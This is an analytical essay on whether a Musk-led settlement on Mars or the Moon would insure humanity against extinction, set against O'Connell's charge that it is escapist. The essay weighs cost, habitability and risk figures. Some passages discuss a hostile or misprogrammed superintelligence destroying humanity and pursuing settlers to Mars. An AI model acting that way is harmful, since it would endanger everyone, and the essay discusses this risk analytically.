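The formula leaves out a possible benefit and a possible risk. One commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that a settlement that still needed Earth might be useful if it could outlast a nuclear winter and then send people home. The post also notes that Daniel Deudney and Émile Torres, two critics of space expansion, have warned of wars between planets. Under the assumptions in the table's top row, the settlement would be a net loss if it added more than a quarter of a percentage point of new risk.

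Even a small cut in extinction risk can look enormously valuable. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill calculate that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. At that rate, the quarter-point cut in the top row is worth 250 billion lives. But any other plan that cut the risk by the same amount would be worth just as much, so the case for Mars depends on how it compares with the alternatives.

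*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, compares Mars with refuges on Earth while defending Musk against *The Economist*, which had called his fear of extinction "claptrap". The writer concedes that refuges on Earth would cost little compared with Mars, but argues that Mars would be more isolated. The long flight would act as a quarantine, weapons would have to cross interplanetary space, and a distant refuge might help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The writer concludes that space refuges are "not crazy", but may not be the best use of the money.

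*The Economist* had also called it "ignoble" to hide from extinction, which is close to O'Connell's complaint about escape. The Oxford reply is that villagers who move uphill from a coast prone to tsunamis do nothing shameful, and that only abandoning others is ignoble. I think that is right, and the first settlers would also be moving somewhere far more dangerous than Earth.

### Asteroids and hostile AI

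The case for a backup planet is easiest to make for asteroids, because no single impact could hit both worlds. An impact is also among the least likely ways for humanity to end. Bostrom called the risk "real but very small" and thought a nuclear-armed rocket would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid if astronomers saw it in time. He left supervolcanoes, which Musk mentions, off his main list because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity. One of the six recommendations in his paper is to support programmes that track asteroids, but none is to settle another planet.

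Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence is very different. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system, including Mars, into a giant calculating device.

Whether AI is irrelevant to the insurance argument depends on how close *c* is to 100 percent. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at about one in a million. A settlement with a 50 percent chance of being ready would cut that risk by 0.00005 percentage points. His figure for AI is one in ten. If all of those catastrophes were extinctions and 95 percent of them reached Mars, the same settlement would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points, or 5,000 times as much. The insurance argument may therefore depend on the unusual cases in which people on Mars survive an AI that kills everyone on Earth.

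*Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that some settlers might survive a hostile AI by cutting off all communication with Earth, perhaps with the help of an AI of their own, and that the hostile AI would need an odd set of motives to hunt them down. A commenter replies that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably do the same across the solar system, where settlements would be more fragile, and that the need for raw materials would be motive enough. The commenter has the better argument about Mars, because it is only months away by spacecraft and a settlement that relied on computers for its air would be an easy target.

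Musk reportedly heard this objection from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. *The Control Key* (2023), Time's extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, gives Hassabis's account. The two met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis later visited Musk's rocket factory. In the canteen, Musk told him that Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

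Later versions give Hassabis a sharper reply. Gizmodo, summarizing a New York Times report, has him say that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them. In a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, excerpted in New Savanna (2025), Thiel told the story as a contest between two proud men, in which Hassabis says, "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", and Musk goes quiet. The versions agree that Hassabis raised AI and Musk fell silent, so something like this conversation probably took place. The line about AI following Musk to Mars is less certain, since it is missing from Hassabis's account in Time and Thiel said he was giving only "the rough conversation".

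Thiel added a claim that supports O'Connell's argument. According to UnHerd (2025), he said that Mars "was supposed to be a political project", and that in 2024 Musk came to believe that the "socialist" US government and "woke AI" would follow him there. This is better evidence of a wish to escape politics than anything reviewers quote from Pasadena, because Thiel has known Musk since they worked at PayPal. But Thiel is guessing at what Musk thinks, and the claim sounds a lot like Thiel's own politics. Douthat objected that Musk might still believe in Mars and have decided to win some political battles first.

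### Is longtermism O'Connell's target?

No reviewer or interviewer reports that O'Connell's chapter uses the word "longtermism", which is unsurprising because he finished his reporting in 2018. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* dates the movement's "coming out party" to 2022, when MacAskill published a best-seller that Musk endorsed. The study of existential risk is older. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres trace its beginnings to a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook and say that longtermism shaped the field only later. O'Connell knew that earlier outlook well from writing *To Be a Machine*.

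Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, connected the billionaires' plans with longtermism in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). The essay lists Thiel's New Zealand retreat, Branson's private island and Musk's wish to move to Mars. Torres writes that one might suspect rich men play down climate change because they expect to escape it, but suggests a "deeper reason" is that longtermists care most about the far future. On that timescale, even a catastrophe that killed billions would matter little as long as humanity recovered.

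Torres asks the reader to imagine two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. Greaves and MacAskill's arithmetic could make the two choices equally good, which Torres finds appalling. The objection is especially strong against the insurance argument, because a backup planet does so little for people on Earth. It is weaker against Zubrin, who promises Earth new inventions. It also does not show that longtermists must favour Mars, since Bostrom and Ord both put more weight on preventing catastrophes than on surviving them.

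O'Connell and Torres both object to the neglect of people alive today, but they explain it in nearly opposite ways. O'Connell argues that Mars enthusiasts want to be free of obligations to other people, while Torres argues that longtermists accept obligations to so many future people that they give little weight to the living.

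## Where the two views part and what the evidence shows

O'Connell criticizes what Mars enthusiasts want, while Musk makes a case for what a settlement would do. Both could be right, because a settlement could protect its residents from a disaster on Earth even if they moved there to get away from other people. The two views conflict over whether the settlers' motives would affect the kind of settlement they build, whether it could outlive Earth, and whether building it would help or harm everyone who stays behind.

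### Do motives matter?

A bad motive cannot make the insurance argument false, because the odds of a catastrophe do not depend on how Musk feels about other people. But the builders of a settlement will choose who goes, write the rules and decide who pays, and their motives could affect all of those decisions.

The longest study of advocates gives O'Connell little support. David Valentine, an anthropologist at the University of Minnesota, spent six years among engineers and entrepreneurs who want people to live in space. As his research was ending, he described it in *Failure and the Future*, a post on CASTAC's blog for anthropologists of technology. He writes that these advocates think of space as many real places, each with its own difficulties, and not necessarily as "a site of escape from Earth". Planning for such places means thinking about labour, race, haircuts and privacy as well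 as gravity and air.

The advocates were also more skeptical than their critics might expect. In 2012 a venture called Mars One announced that it would send volunteers on one-way trips to Mars and fund the trips with reality television. The press was enthusiastic for a while, but Valentine's engineers had privately predicted for years that the venture would fail, because they saw practical flaws in the plan.

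Six years of fieldwork should count for more than a weekend at a convention. Still, "not necessarily" allows that some advocates do want to escape, and people who build rockets for a living may talk more practically than convention-goers. *The Mars Delusion* describes Wismayer's visit to hobbyists at the British Interplanetary Society in London, where Jerry Stone, a 71-year-old fellow, told him that a crewed landing would be "a major step in the advancement of humanity". Wismayer writes that men like Stone grew up with the Apollo missions and just want to reach Mars. They share the nostalgia O'Connell noticed, but show no obvious wish to get away from people.

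SpaceX's public language fits O'Connell's reading better. In *An anticipatory regime of multiplanetary life*, Young and Docherty (2024) analysed Musk's speeches and posts, the company's rocket designs, its pictures of a Martian base, and two T-shirts with the slogans "Nuke Mars" and "Occupy Mars". They argue that SpaceX treats the ruin of Earth as inevitable and presents Mars as the way out, and that this distracts people from what they could do on Earth. They also quote the terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, which required customers to agree that Mars is "a free planet" where no government on Earth has authority. Young and Docherty read this clause as a joke with a serious libertarian point.

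"Inevitable" is too strong, because in a 2020 interview with the Mars Society, which they themselves quote, Musk listed nuclear war, a supervolcano or comet, and the chance that humans "might just self-extinguish", and called these "just risks". Their evidence about politics is better. The Starlink clause closely resembles the remark in Pasadena about a planet without the EPA, but it comes from the company that plans to build the settlement.

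Although Zubrin has spent a lifetime campaigning for Mars, he shares O'Connell's dislike of Musk's misanthropy. He told Wismayer that he finds it "morally repellent", and said of Musk that "power has clearly gone to his head".

Company documents are better evidence than interviews of who would govern and who would pay. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), Musk held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before the company sold shares to the public. In January the board had granted him a billion shares. To collect them all, he must bring SpaceX to a market value of $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. In June Fortune (2026) valued the award at $165 billion and pointed out that Musk must still be working for SpaceX when the colony reaches that population. The reported conditions don't require the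 colony to be self-sufficient, so Musk could earn his shares with one that depended on shipments from Earth, even though it would fail his own test of a backup.

The money comes from several groups that have no vote on Mars. Musk has thanked Starlink's customers for helping pay for the journey, and the new shareholders have added capital. American taxpayers fund a $2.9 billion NASA contract for a version of SpaceX's Starship rocket that can land on the Moon.

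Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that settlers would be free. Everyone would depend on the same fragile machines for air, so, as he told Wismayer, "any one person can bring the whole thing down". The authorities would have to guard against anyone who might do so. They would also control the air, and nobody could leave. The main legal protection is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space but has no means of enforcement.

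A draft constitution for the settlement would settle more of this disagreement than another study of advocates' psychology. It would have to establish who owns the air supply, whether residents can vote the company out, and whether a worker who owes the fare can quit, which matters if anyone takes up the Pasadena proposal for indentured servants. Researchers could also test advocates' motives by asking whether they would give up Mars for a cheaper refuge on Earth that protected humanity equally well. Those who mainly want to protect humanity should say yes.

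### Could a settlement live without Earth?

Kelly Weinersmith, an ecologist, and her husband Zach, a cartoonist, set out to write a cheerful book about how close space settlement was, but four years of research changed their minds. *Why Settling Mars Is a Terrible Idea* (2023), Scientific American's review of the resulting book, *A City on Mars* (2023), reports that they began calling themselves "space bastards" because they were more pessimistic than almost anyone else in the field.

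The air on Mars is 95 percent carbon dioxide, at less than 1 percent of Earth's surface pressure. Because the air is so thin and the planet has no global magnetic field, radiation at the surface averages about 50 times the level on Earth. Wismayer cites experiments at the University of California, Irvine, in which mice given radiation doses like those in space suffered lasting damage to the nervous system. Martian soil also contains perchlorates, salts that can disrupt the thyroid.

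Zubrin says the radiation "is not a showstopper". His settlers would live under domes or in tunnels cut into the bedrock, draw water from the permafrost, wash the soil before planting crops, and make methane fuel by combining carbon dioxide from the air with hydrogen from the water. His case on radiation and soil is reasonable, because a few metres of rock stop most radiation and perchlorates dissolve in water. Those remedies would make life on Mars cramped and expensive, but they require no new science.

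Low gravity is a harder problem because a habitat's walls can't protect people from it. Kelly Weinersmith told Wismayer that the thought of women giving birth on Mars scares her most, because "we absolutely do not know if that's safe". Weightlessness weakens muscle and bone and shifts blood around the body, but fewer than 700 people have been to space, and almost all experienced weightlessness rather than the partial gravity of Mars. The effect of 38 percent of Earth's gravity on a pregnancy could be trivial or severe. The Weinersmiths half-jokingly propose a "pregnodrome", a giant spinning ring in which a woman would spend nine months at Earth's gravity.

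When she raised the subject with enthusiasts, they told her that women give birth in harsh conditions on Earth all the time. That is a bad answer, because all of those births took place in normal gravity. It also doesn't address O'Connell's objection about children who never chose Mars.

The science writer Adam Becker goes further than the Weinersmiths in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He writes that "Mars would make Antarctica look like Tahiti" and concludes that a large city there "probably isn't possible in the first place" and, later, that "We aren't leaving the Earth". The Space Review's 2025 review of the book accepts his list of hazards but accuses him of confusing what people can't do now with what they can't do ever. It draws a comparison with trying to build an F-35 fighter jet in 1925. The reviewer also catches Becker mistakenly blaming the failure of 1970s plans for giant orbiting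 colonies partly on the mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that nobody has ever built at any scale.

The reviewer is right about "ever". This supports the case for reaching Mars eventually, but it does much less for the insurance argument, because a settlement works as insurance only if it is ready before the catastrophe. Similarly, a country in 1925 that needed an F-35 by 1940 should have planned to do without one, even though the plane was eventually built.

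Zubrin himself thinks a city of a million is not "a realistic scenario". He imagines about 50,000 people with some 800 soccer fields of pressurized living space and more than three times as much farmland. Each person would have roughly 110 square metres of living space and at least 340 of farmland, all sealed against the Martian air. The settlers would still buy from Earth whatever they could not make. Musk's city of a million would need twenty times the area, as well as factories to replace every import.

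Musk has kept pushing back his dates for reaching Mars. According to Quillette (2025), his first timetable for the rocket that became Starship had cargo leaving for Mars in 2022 and people in 2024. In 2024 he predicted an uncrewed flight in less than five years, people in less than ten, and a city perhaps in 20 years but "for sure in 30, civilization secured". In May 2025 he planned to send 500 landers in 2033, each carrying 300 tons of cargo. SpaceX would need about seven of these 150,000-ton shipments to deliver the million tons he thinks a self-sufficient settlement requires.

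In February 2026 Musk changed his destination from Mars to the Moon. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) reproduces his announcement that SpaceX would build a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than 20. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, whereas they can leave for Mars only every 26 months and take six months to get there. Musk said the overriding priority was "securing the future of civilization and the Moon is faster".

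Musk's shift to the Moon counts against the idea that he is desperate to leave Earth. A man who wanted to get as far as possible from governments and other people would be unlikely to choose somewhere two days away. The decision looks more like that of someone who wants a backup soon, but a change in his business may also explain it. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* (2026) points out that the Moon was always faster to reach, and for years Musk did not care. By the time he changed his mind, SpaceX had just bought xAI, his AI company, and he wanted lunar factories to build AI satellites and a mass driver to launch them into deep space. Zubrin suspects that the money explains the decision.

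Zubrin also called the plan "a huge mistake", because the Moon lacks the carbon and hydrogen that settlers would need to survive. Musk has conceded that fuel is relatively scarce there. The Moon's gravity is only a sixth of Earth's, so its effects on pregnancy and childhood are even less certain than those of Mars's gravity. A base may be quickest to build on the Moon, but the Moon may be a much worse place than Mars for one that can survive without deliveries.

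By July Musk was optimistic about both Mars and the Moon. He told an interviewer that SpaceX would put people on Mars within five years and thousands there within 10 to 12, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026) reports that he also hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, a number he admitted was outrageous when only about a dozen people had ever been there. Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reports that in December he hoped Starship would land on Mars without a crew in five to six years, and on the Moon in late 2028. In five months, his forecast for roughly the same date had changed from the first people on Mars to the first uncrewed landing. The first cargo flight was six years away in 2016 and is still about that far off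 ten years later.

The rocket has made real progress in the meantime. Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, 2026, and released satellites, though SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). A photograph in RT en Español's *Musk pone fecha al aterrizaje de su gigantesca nave espacial en Marte* (2026) shows the launch tower catching a returning ship on November 14. Between those flights, Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, wrote that Starship still had "major capabilities to demonstrate" before full missions to the Moon or Mars. It must refuel in space to travel beyond Earth orbit, and by February SpaceX had repeatedly delayed testing this. Experts interviewed for Aerospace America's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* worried about many other steps that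 no organization has carried out.

SpaceX is more cautious when it writes to investors. *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (Wang, 2026) reports a warning in the company's filing that settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technologies and may never be profitable. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that the settlements will fail. But the prospectus also gives no date for the Mars colony, and Musk himself estimated in February that a city there would take until after 2046. Given his record so far, it would be sensible to expect it later than he estimates, and the city would not necessarily be self-sufficient at first.

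We would learn more from two experiments than from any launch date. One would breed mice for several generations in an orbiting centrifuge that reproduces Martian gravity, and the other would have a few dozen people live for years in a sealed habitat without deliveries. Kelly Weinersmith favours a similar approach she calls "wait-and-go-big", in which an international station on the Moon would run long biological and technical trials before anyone tried an outpost on Mars. She isn't optimistic that this will happen, though Musk's Moon base could serve the purpose if he put the research first.

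### Does the project help or harm people on Earth?

Young and Docherty answer each of Musk's three threats with an alternative, but don't give the costs. They say nuclear disarmament could make a world war less dangerous, protecting ecosystems could keep Earth habitable, and reducing extreme inequality could make humanity less likely to destroy itself.

A rough cost comparison is still possible. Wismayer puts SpaceX's current launch price at around $1,500 per kilogram. At that price, launching Musk's million tons into Earth orbit would cost $1.5 trillion. Starship may be far cheaper, but that figure leaves out the cargo itself, the journey on to Mars and decades of support. NASA's DART mission, which changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, cost about $325 million. The 500 bunkers that O'Connell toured in South Dakota would cost, when empty, $17.5 million in total.

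A refuge designed to preserve humanity would need years of food, clean air and people with the skills to start again. Suppose it cost $1.5 billion, a thousandth of the launch bill for Mars. In the illustrative figures used earlier, a settlement with an even chance of being ready in time cut the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points, so the refuge would be equally good value if it cut the risk by 0.0025 percentage points. It might achieve that small reduction in the risk from a pandemic or a long winter after a nuclear war, but probably not in the risk from a hostile AI, which could reach a bunker more easily than Mars.

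Advocates reply that humanity can do both. Becker's critic in The Space Review writes that space was never going to be the only solution to our problems, but that calling it useless is "equally flawed". Current spending supports the advocates' reply, since NASA's entire budget is about $25 billion a year, well under 1 percent of federal spending, and cancelling every plan for Mars would free very little money for climate or health. Their reply would be weaker if the cost of going to Mars ever approached a trillion dollars.

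It also assumes that governments will choose to do both. For 2026 the White House asked for an extra $1 billion to prepare for sending people to Mars while proposing severe cuts to NASA's science. Congress instead passed a budget close to the previous year's. Mars did not cause the proposed cuts, but the White House proposed them even though Mars would cost little.

The complaint is about attention as well as money. Young and Docherty, like O'Connell in his columns on climate technology, worry that a spectacular future elsewhere draws attention from urgent work on Earth. This is plausible, but Young and Docherty studied what SpaceX shows its audience, not how the audience responds. Researchers could test the claim by showing one of Musk's talks to half of a large random sample, then comparing the two halves' support for climate policy or disarmament. If the talk made no difference, the charge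 of distraction would be much weaker.

Deudney thinks settlement would be dangerous even if it cost nothing. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that space travel has never been separate from weapons, since the first people in orbit rode on technology built for nuclear missiles. Engineers who learn to push asteroids away from Earth will also know how to push one towards it, creating what he calls a "planetoid bomb". People on Mars may change, through evolution or bioengineering, until they and people on Earth see each other as monsters. He expects rival powers with nuclear technology, looking down on Earth, to be "perfectly primed for conflict". He would allow only cautious expansion that served Earth.

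Zubrin expects the opposite. He told Wismayer that human conflict comes from one idea, "that there isn't enough for everyone", and that a thriving Mars would disprove it. When Wismayer objected that past frontiers had been bloody, Zubrin conceded that Mars is not "a foolproof guarantee against folly".

Deudney's asteroid example is a problem for both sides, because asteroid defence is also one of the best alternatives to a backup planet. His fear of war between worlds is more specific to settlement, and it is a problem for the insurance argument. A colony too weak to threaten Earth would probably be too weak to survive without it. A colony would therefore become dangerous to Earth at about the same time as it began to protect humanity, and nobody can yet say whether the danger or the protection would be greater.

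Musk's plans for AI raise a nearer danger. Each year, he wants to launch satellites with 100 to 200 gigawatts of AI computing power from Earth, and far more from the Moon. American AI data centres used about four gigawatts in 2024, according to a Deloitte estimate quoted by The Space Review. AI is the largest of the shared risks by Ord's estimates. If so much extra computing brought dangerous AI sooner, or left less time to make it safe, SpaceX could add more risk than its settlements remove. Musk could answer that other companies will build the same systems anyway. Even then, people on Earth would depend on the AI being safe, and a city on the Moon would do little to help them if it wasn't.
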